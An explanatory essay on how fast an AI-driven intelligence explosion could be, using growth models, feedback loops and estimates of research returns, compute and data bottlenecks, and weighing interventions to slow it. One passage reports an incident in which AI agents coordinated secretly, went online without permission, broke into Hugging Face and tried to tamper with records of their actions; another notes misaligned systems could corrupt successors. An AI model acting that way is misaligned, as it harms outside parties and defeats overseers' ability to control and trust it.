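# Reducing the risk of a fast intelligence explosion: possible interventions and how to evaluate them

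## What a fast intelligence explosion is, and why its speed matters

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea is that AI systems become good enough at AI research to help build better systems, which then help build even better ones. Nobody yet knows whether this feedback loop can run that fast. If it can, the companies and governments in charge would have to make many major decisions in very little time, which is why some researchers have started looking for ways to slow it down.

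The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who set out the argument in 1965 and published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out this condition.

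Good was probably overconfident. His argument supports the claim that one machine could design a better one, but the next improvement could be slower or smaller if the easy ideas run out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the step that Good left implicit, in which the first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement, a term he uses both for gains that quickly fizzle out and for the extreme case, an explosion.

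Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. To start, the loop requires only human-level AI in a narrow sense, which is AI that can do every task of AI research as well as a leading human researcher, at a practical cost. Such a system might still be very bad at other work, such as running a hospital. It matters because a company can run a great many copies of it.

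*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many human researchers' work AI systems could do. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It does not establish how much 20 million copies would achieve together, since they might well duplicate each other's work.

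### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own development: software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and add to one another, so the last column of the table gives the chance that progress accelerates once each loop has joined those above it.

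| Loop | What AI systems do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and code | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and better chipmaking tools | Many months to fit the technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories, with the help of robots | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

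These percentages are Forethought's own and very rough, and they set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The software loop is the quickest mainly because of the delays in the third column. A developer can use an improved model for the next round of research almost as soon as it exists. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning an existing model or giving it better tools, don't need a new model and can take only days. A better chip design can't be used until a factory has made the chips. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one loop the generation time, and it limits how sudden an intelligence explosion can be, however clever the systems are. Forethought makes the same point about all three loops, though it expects the delays to shrink as AI improves the technology behind them.

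AI is also likely to fully automate software research before chip research or chip production. Software research happens on computers, the AI companies own the records of how their staff do it, and AI systems already write most of the code inside those companies. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on through apprenticeship, mostly at firms that don't build AI, and its experiments are physical. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

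The software loop, which runs on better algorithms, data and code alone, is the fastest but also the least certain to accelerate. A software intelligence explosion might peter out, and progress could then continue at roughly the pace of the early 2020s until chip design and chip production joined in, becoming very fast only after that. People choosing an intervention still have reason to worry most about the software case, both because it is fast and because it offers few places where someone could notice it or hold it up. It can run on chips that a company already owns, probably in the United States. A wider explosion would also depend on chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and eventually on mines, power stations and building sites in many countries, so people in any of these places could notice or delay it.

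### Why speed is itself a danger

The speed of an intelligence explosion matters largely because other things may not speed up by the same factor. Ord expects AI-driven research to advance capabilities faster than safety research, faster than a company can deliberate, and faster than society can understand and respond. The size of the mismatch depends on the field. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, by contrast, AI might help to design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time.

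A fast explosion would also weaken human oversight. As AI systems take over more of the research, people lose both the opportunities to catch faults and the expertise to recognise them, and AI systems can't yet do the overseeing reliably. Part of this would happen in a slow transition too, because automation itself causes it, but a fast one would also remove the chance to notice the loss and retrain people. Losing oversight is more dangerous here than in most automation because each system helps to build the next. A fault in one generation could pass to all the later ones, and a system whose aims differ from its makers' could deliberately corrupt its successors.

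Society also learns from moderately capable AI systems, as long as there is time to study them. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on computer security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, and an independent investigation came out in August. At today's pace, a month's wait for findings is tolerable because the systems under investigation are still close to the best available. If years of progress happened in that month, the findings would describe systems that nobody used any more. Ord similarly argues that bigger jumps between released models leave the public with fewer intermediate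 systems whose ill effects it can learn from.

Speed also matters because it can widen the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, which at today's pace means six months of progress to make up. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace, and the rival may never catch up. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead of this kind into a decisive military one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Checks on power within a country are vulnerable in the same way, because they work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else.

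There are also serious arguments against slowing AI down. Faster progress would bring benefits such as medical cures sooner, possibly by years or decades, and a delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI would have cured. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions respond. Chan and colleagues concede that a sudden rise in AI capability need not change the world equally suddenly, because experiments and supply chains take time, and systems may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they become superhuman at everything. Rivals might also copy the leader quickly enough to preserve some balance of power.

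The point about safety research is the hardest to answer, because if AI can do that research, faster AI will do it faster. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* agrees that automating alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) would help a great deal, since human researchers are too few and too slow. But it argues that at each stage humans or AIs must make sure the next generation will be safe before anyone builds it, and that how long they have to do this still matters. This seems right to me, but how much extra time is worthwhile depends on how well AI does at safety research compared with capability research, and there is little evidence on that yet.

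### The critical window

Extra time is most useful during the critical window, the range of AI capability in which work on safety and preparation achieves the most. This window plausibly opens around human-level AI and closes somewhere beyond it, though nobody knows exactly where it starts or ends. Before the window, researchers lack both the systems they most need to study and the AI labour to help study them. After it, people may no longer be able to check what the systems do or correct mistakes.

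The test of an intervention is how much time it adds inside the window. Suppose the transition would otherwise pass through the window in six months. Delaying human-level AI by a year, with no effect afterwards, would leave those six months unchanged. An intervention that stretched them to twelve without delaying human-level AI would do better on this test, even though it adds less time overall. The delay could even do harm if chips or algorithms piled up unused in the meantime (an "overhang") and made the later passage through the window faster.

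The time before the window is still useful because some work is feasible only then. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples: agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, and reform of slow-moving institutions. A legislature that needs three years to change its procedures can't do so in a twelve-month window.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year its backers now expect. The backers argue that slowing down would reduce several risks, including loss of control and mass unemployment, and they want the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify.

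### Design choices and outside rules

A developer has some control over the speed of the loop through its design choices, which include what kind of system to build, how many copies to run on research, and whether a person or an AI system decides when to start on the next generation. For example, a company could limit its research to 10,000 copies, or require a named group of people to approve each training run before it begins.

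Unlike a developer's own design choices, a law, industry standard or treaty binds the developer whether or not it agrees, provided that somebody enforces it. The same restriction can be imposed either way. A government could require the same limit of 10,000 copies, for example. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability gains, pauses at set levels of capability and bans on certain approaches, and he thinks that any of them could be introduced through legislation, industry practice or company policy. Who imposes a limit doesn't change its effect on the growth of AI capability, but it matters a great deal to whether the limit lasts. A company can adopt a design choice without asking anyone, and can drop it just as easily when a competitor pulls ahead.

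Proposals for managing a fast transition are older than today's AI systems. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and take control, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) distinguished a controlled explosion from an uncontrolled one and recommended ways to make the controlled kind more likely. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey of the field, published in a journal as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), sorted proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AI system, and safety through the system's internal design.

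Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan in advance, and preferred to leave later generations with better information, coordination and technical knowledge. He also asked what kinds of "explosion-resistant systems" people could build. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, argued that if each AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the odds of survival shrink with every project until something ends the period of risk. At a 5% risk per project, they fall below one half after fourteen projects. Dewey saw four ways the period could end: international coordination, an AI system that itself holds power, a project that uses AI to prevent dangerous rivals, or some other decisive technological advantage. Slowing the loop is not one of the four, except where coordination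 brings it about, but it could give people more time to reach one of them.

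## Calculating how fast progress would be without intervention

Estimating how much time an intervention adds requires a baseline estimate of how fast progress would be without any intervention. Researchers can't measure this directly because fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, so they calculate it with a small model that economists use to relate research effort to technological progress. The model is crude and its results depend on uncertain numbers, but it is still useful for comparing interventions as long as they all start from the same baseline.

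### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy and L for the number of people doing research. In the AI version, A is software efficiency, which is how much AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware yields. A starts at 1, and A = 10 means that the same chips do ten times as much work as at the start. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

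The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each further improvement takes more work than the last, and a larger β means the difficulty rises faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

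What matters for an intelligence explosion is the growth rate of A, or the "pace" for short. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

pace = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose L is a fixed number of human researchers and β is 0.6. By the time A has risen tenfold, the pace has fallen to 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter, of what it was. So a constant research staff makes slower and slower progress. Jones argued that technology still kept growing exponentially because the population kept growing too.

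Full automation removes the need for more people. AI labour is the compute that runs the AI systems (C) times software efficiency, so L = C·A. An improvement in software now enlarges the research workforce, even if the company doesn't buy a single chip. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

pace = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If compute stays constant, A^(λ−β) is the only part of the pace that changes. The pace rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. In the example above, β is 0.6. If λ is 1, a tenfold rise in A makes the remaining ideas about four times as hard to find but also provides ten times as much labour, so the pace rises by a factor of 2.5.

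People usually express this condition with a number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. His r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but their values differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, his r is 1.4 and λ/β is 1.67. From here on, r means λ/β.

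### The reference case

The reference case is a worked example of this model, with λ = 1, β = 0.6 and an initial growth rate of 1.5 a year. If that rate never changed, A would rise about 4.5-fold (e^1.5) in a year. It starts when AI research becomes fully automated, and compute stays constant afterwards. These illustrative values are a round-numbered version of a published estimate, not measurements.

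With these values the equation becomes dA/dt = 1.5·A^1.4. Its solution, with t in years, is:

A = (1 − 0.6t)^(−2.5)

pace = 1.5 / (1 − 0.6t)

| Software efficiency (A) | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1× | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 12.0 | 2.5× | 2.2 months |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3× | 27 days |
| 316 | 18.0 | 10× | 17 days |
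| 1,000 | 18.7 | 16× | 11 days |

The pace of progress reaches ten times its starting value after 1.5 years. The first tenfold gain in software efficiency takes a year, the next takes less than five months, and the one after that takes less than two. Efficiency therefore rises from 10 to 1,000 times its starting level in about 6.7 months. This range can serve as a proxy for the critical window, and interventions can be judged by how much they lengthen those 6.7 months. Nobody knows which levels of software efficiency the real window covers, or whether it corresponds to a range of efficiency at all.

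Small changes in β greatly affect the result. If β were 1, so that it exactly cancelled λ, the pace would stay at 1.5 a year and the same increase from 10 to 1,000 would take 37 months. If β were 1.4, it would take about 22 years. Someone who believes β is 1.4 has little reason to slow progress down, so the choice of intervention depends heavily on the evidence on r.

The estimate behind the reference case is in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' article. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and add up nine of them, for a total of about 17 months, which they round to a year and a half. By then,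 AI would advance about as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

The reference case closely matches the averaged estimates. The difference between λ and β is 0.40, each doubling also takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 18 months instead of 17. But r is 1.67 in the reference case and about 1.39 in the averaged estimates. r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ−β and the initial pace determine how quickly. Forecasts with the same r can therefore differ by months. If λ were 1 and r were 1.39, β would have to be 0.72. Progress would then reach the tenfold pace after 26 months and take 11 months to go from 10 to 1,000, instead of 6.7.

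The choice of λ also affects how well some interventions appear to work. Halving the compute that runs AI researchers would halve the pace in the reference case, but with λ = 1.40 it would cut the pace by a factor of 2.6. A value of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, since duplicated effort can only reduce what each researcher adds. The reference case uses λ = 1, so it assumes no duplication, which probably overestimates how fast an AI company running millions of copies of the same system would make progress.

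All the times in the table also depend on the initial pace, and doubling that pace would halve them. A steady doubling every 4.5 months is a growth rate of about 1.8 a year. Ho and Whitfill use 1.1 a year for the efficiency of training language models. The initial pace in the reference case is between these two rates.

A bigger uncertainty is whether progress would still be at today's pace when automation is complete. Chan and colleagues start their calculation from today's pace, as does the reference case. But Forethought expects progress to speed up when AI first takes over the work, whether or not it accelerates further after that. If this initial speed-up tripled the pace, the 6.7 months would shrink to a little over two.

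### What the equation leaves out

Jones's equation has a single number for research effort, so it can't distinguish more researchers from better ones. Tadepalli points out that the equation absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

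Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from the amount of work they get out of each chip. In the model, whichever of the two improves more slowly limits how fast AI progresses. If AI systems need less compute to run but still can't do certain tasks, those tasks limit overall progress. If they can do more tasks but need just as much compute to run, the same chips have to cover more work. The reference case avoids this problem only by assuming that AI systems can already do every research task.

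Ord also points out that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and the intelligence of each system need not change. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. Chan and colleagues try to include smarter systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability. They call that assumption potentially questionable. It could underestimate the effect of smarter systems, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

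The equation may also not hold at such speeds. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. During a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

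The formula for the reference case has a similar defect. At 20 months, 1 − 0.6t reaches zero and A becomes infinite, so its graph rises towards a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the formula may fit well for a while but must fail before the asymptote. It can still be useful, just as exponential growth is useful for describing the early spread of a disease. But this raises the question of what would make the formula fail, and whether that would happen before or after the critical window.

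### Why generation time matters

Ord answers in part that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when it actually comes in steps. An AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can start work. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. A continuous equation describes the howl well enough because these steps are so short, but it may fail for AI development, where steps can last months.

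Suppose every generation takes the same time, however good the systems become. Only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite amount to A. A can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't reach an asymptote. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. An asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

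The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the AI systems now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. The total stays under four years, however many doublings there are.

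Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts that each generation adds to A. Growth runs up to a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the generation times is finite.
- The sum of all the gains in A is infinite.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases:

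- **No asymptote:** The nth generation takes 1/n of the time of the first, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are colossal, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the process never gets through infinitely many generations in a finite time.
- **Asymptote:** The nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first, which is only slightly shorter, and adds a mere 1/n to A. These generation times have a finite sum and the gains don't, so A becomes infinite in finite time.

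The case without an asymptote can be more dangerous than the case with one. Suppose that A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a month. Without an asymptote, A passes 2,000 in less than two months, and one generation later it has more than 600 digits. With an asymptote, A takes almost nine months to reach 10 and more than eight years to reach 1,000. The theorem only describes where growth eventually leads, so calculating how long the critical window lasts still requires putting in numbers.

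Fixed generations would slow progress considerably in the reference case. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, about the time Forethought says it takes to train a leading model, and does all the research until the next one replaces it. With the other values unchanged, A reaches roughly 10 after 15 months and roughly 1,000 after 27, so the passage takes about 12 months instead of 6.7. Most of the extra time falls inside the window, because the continuous formula has efficiency doubling in weeks there. But progress would still be extremely fast by the end of the window, when a single generation would multiply A by more than five.

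This is also why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time, the time A takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. The last column of the table above gives doubling times, so it doesn't show how many generations fit into the window or how many chances people would have to intervene between them. A rule requiring a minimum review time between generations would set a lower limit on generation time.

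When progress comes in discrete generations that can't become arbitrarily short, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote becomes the normal case. In Jones's continuous equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Other continuous equations avoid this only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = A·log(A), where A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord thinks this form is plausible if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows.

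Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent. A statement like "AI progress is exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove an asymptote, however, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

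### How short can generations get?

It is unclear how far generation times could fall. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. They suggest that AI systems could keep speeding up both, so the time these take need not stop progress from accelerating. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that they could get arbitrarily close to zero.

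Some loops are already very short. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the way developers train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. A developer can try the quick improvements first, but would eventually have to wait for the slow ones.

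If generation times do have a minimum, and each generation improves A by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI systems take over more of the work and generations get shorter. The pace keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generations can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher, fully automated pace.
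- **Phase 3:** A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling in phase 3 could come from the limits of today's chips or algorithms, from a lack of training data, or from the growing complexity of the systems. Ord stresses that it might be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. It could also be very high. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, whereas the passage from 10 to 1,000 ends after three.

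The reference case models only phase 1, in which the pace keeps rising, so it would overestimate progress once phase 2 began. But the error within the window may be small. If the pace rose to ten times its starting value and then stayed there, software efficiency would take 6.9 months to go from 10 to 1,000, instead of 6.7, because most of that time passes before the pace reaches its limit. A natural limit would give people much more time only if it took effect while A was still near the start of the window.

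Ord warns against taking comfort from his own result. Even if an asymptote is out of reach, AI could still speed up research by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, with many of the same dangers. In the reference case, a constant ten times the initial pace would take A from 10 to 1,000 in 3.7 months, a little over half the time it takes when the pace starts lower and accelerates.

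## Judging whether a fast transition is likely

The reference case shows how fast progress would be if AI systems did all AI research and r were 1.67, but it gives no reason to expect either. The argument for a fast transition has four premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do all, or nearly all, of the work of AI research.
2. The extra AI labour will speed up research a great deal, even if the number of chips stays the same.
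3. Each improvement in software will add more AI labour than the next improvement requires, so progress will keep accelerating.
4. This will continue long enough to take AI through the critical window.

Five frictions could make one of these premises false: diminishing returns, too little compute for experiments, too little data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs. The evidence on most of them is thin. Some would only slow the transition, while others could stop it from accelerating.

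### How much of AI research can AI systems do?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, summarised the argument for fast automation in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects. The argument is that AI companies are on track to fully automate research engineering within a few years, or at least have a better than 20% chance of doing so. From that point, people would need perhaps five more years to automate the rest of AI research without AI help, and presumably less with help from the automated engineers.

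There is good evidence for the engineering half of this. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete projects that would take a skilled person several months, though Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. One automated system has already generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

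AI systems' abilities vary much more from task to task than human researchers' do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 still can't do some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

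Research also depends on "taste", meaning judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on AI's taste. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. But in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that AI still has difficulty with execution as well as with choosing good ideas.

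### Diminishing returns

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). For each field, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with existing estimates of software progress. Those estimates gave only an average growth rate for each field, not yearly figures, so they started from a wide range of values for λ and β and worked out which fitted the data best.

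The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so research could soon fizzle out (r below 1) or explode (r above 1). Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) applied similar methods to computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied similar methods to computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*. The table combines figures that Tadepalli collected with Tadepalli's own estimate. The last column shows what each central estimate would mean for the reference case if λ stayed at 1 and the initial growth rate stayed at 1.5 a year.

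| Field | Source | r (range) | Time for A to go from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 5 months |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 15 months |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 18 months |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 27 months |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 8 years |

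The reference case, at 6.7 months, is near the fast end of this table. Most central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but several are so close to 1 that the acceleration would be mild.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for language models using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers, and got a much lower answer. If software progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put software growth at 1.1 a year, compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85. With compute given two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, so r comes to 0.96. Counting papers, which is also a reasonable way to measure research effort, put r above 1.

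Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models drew on work in computer vision. Counting OpenAI's inputs leaves out academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research inputs and raise the estimate of r.

Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. All these estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some advances help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more with a lot of training compute. Some of the progress that researchers credit to software may therefore be due to chips, in which case r would be lower if compute stayed constant. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's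 initial training, so r could be higher.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments of a given size. Whether this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, for example through better designs or more careful choices about what to test.

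Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different values would imply if AI research were fully automated and compute stayed constant:

- **Above 1:** Labour can make up for missing compute. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in the reference case.
- **Exactly 1:** More labour still helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Progress accelerates if r multiplied by that share is above 1.
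- **Below 1:** Research effort reaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

Even the middle case reverses the reference case's result. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, which leaves one third for labour. This cuts r from 1.67 to 0.56 in the reference case, where software efficiency would then take 11 years instead of 6.7 months to rise from 10 to 1,000. It also brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1.

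To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute compute for labor. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious obstacle.

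But this calculation assumes that an experiment is equally useful however large the best current models are. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also increased.

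More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself. A given experiment takes less compute, but the best models also grow in effective compute, so a company can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests would help. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and AI systems might improve on it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute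 in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define research compute differently.

Even if compute imposed a ceiling, progress could be very fast before reaching it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83. With that value, the formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today.

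If research effort suddenly rose 30-fold and stayed there, with the other values as in the reference case, software efficiency would go from 1 to 10 in about six weeks. It would then take 2.2 years to go from 10 to 1,000, because ideas would become harder to find. So a transition could begin with a sudden jump and never become self-sustaining. An intervention that takes months to set up would miss that jump, which is the most dangerous part.

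Compute could also limit progress if some algorithms are useful only to someone with enough chips to train very large models. Discovering those algorithms early would achieve little, and AI capabilities would stagnate if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that past progress has favoured large-scale training, but this might be because companies kept buying chips and looked for algorithms that made good use of them. Researchers with a constant number of chips might look for different algorithms.

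### Data

Better algorithms may not be enough if there is no new data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are already better than they are.

AI companies have partly got around this by having models generate their own training data. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics or coding problems, check which answers are correct and learn from the correct ones. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI system can change training code, measure whether the change helped and try again. Biology suits it less well, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

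Researchers disagree about how much software progress comes from data. If most of it came from one-off gains, such as filtering out bad web pages, progress could slow once these ran out. Better practice problems for training are a more likely source of continued progress because AI systems can help create them. Ho and Whitfill accept that data could account for most software progress but still think an explosion is conceivable, because AI systems could do much of the work of improving data.

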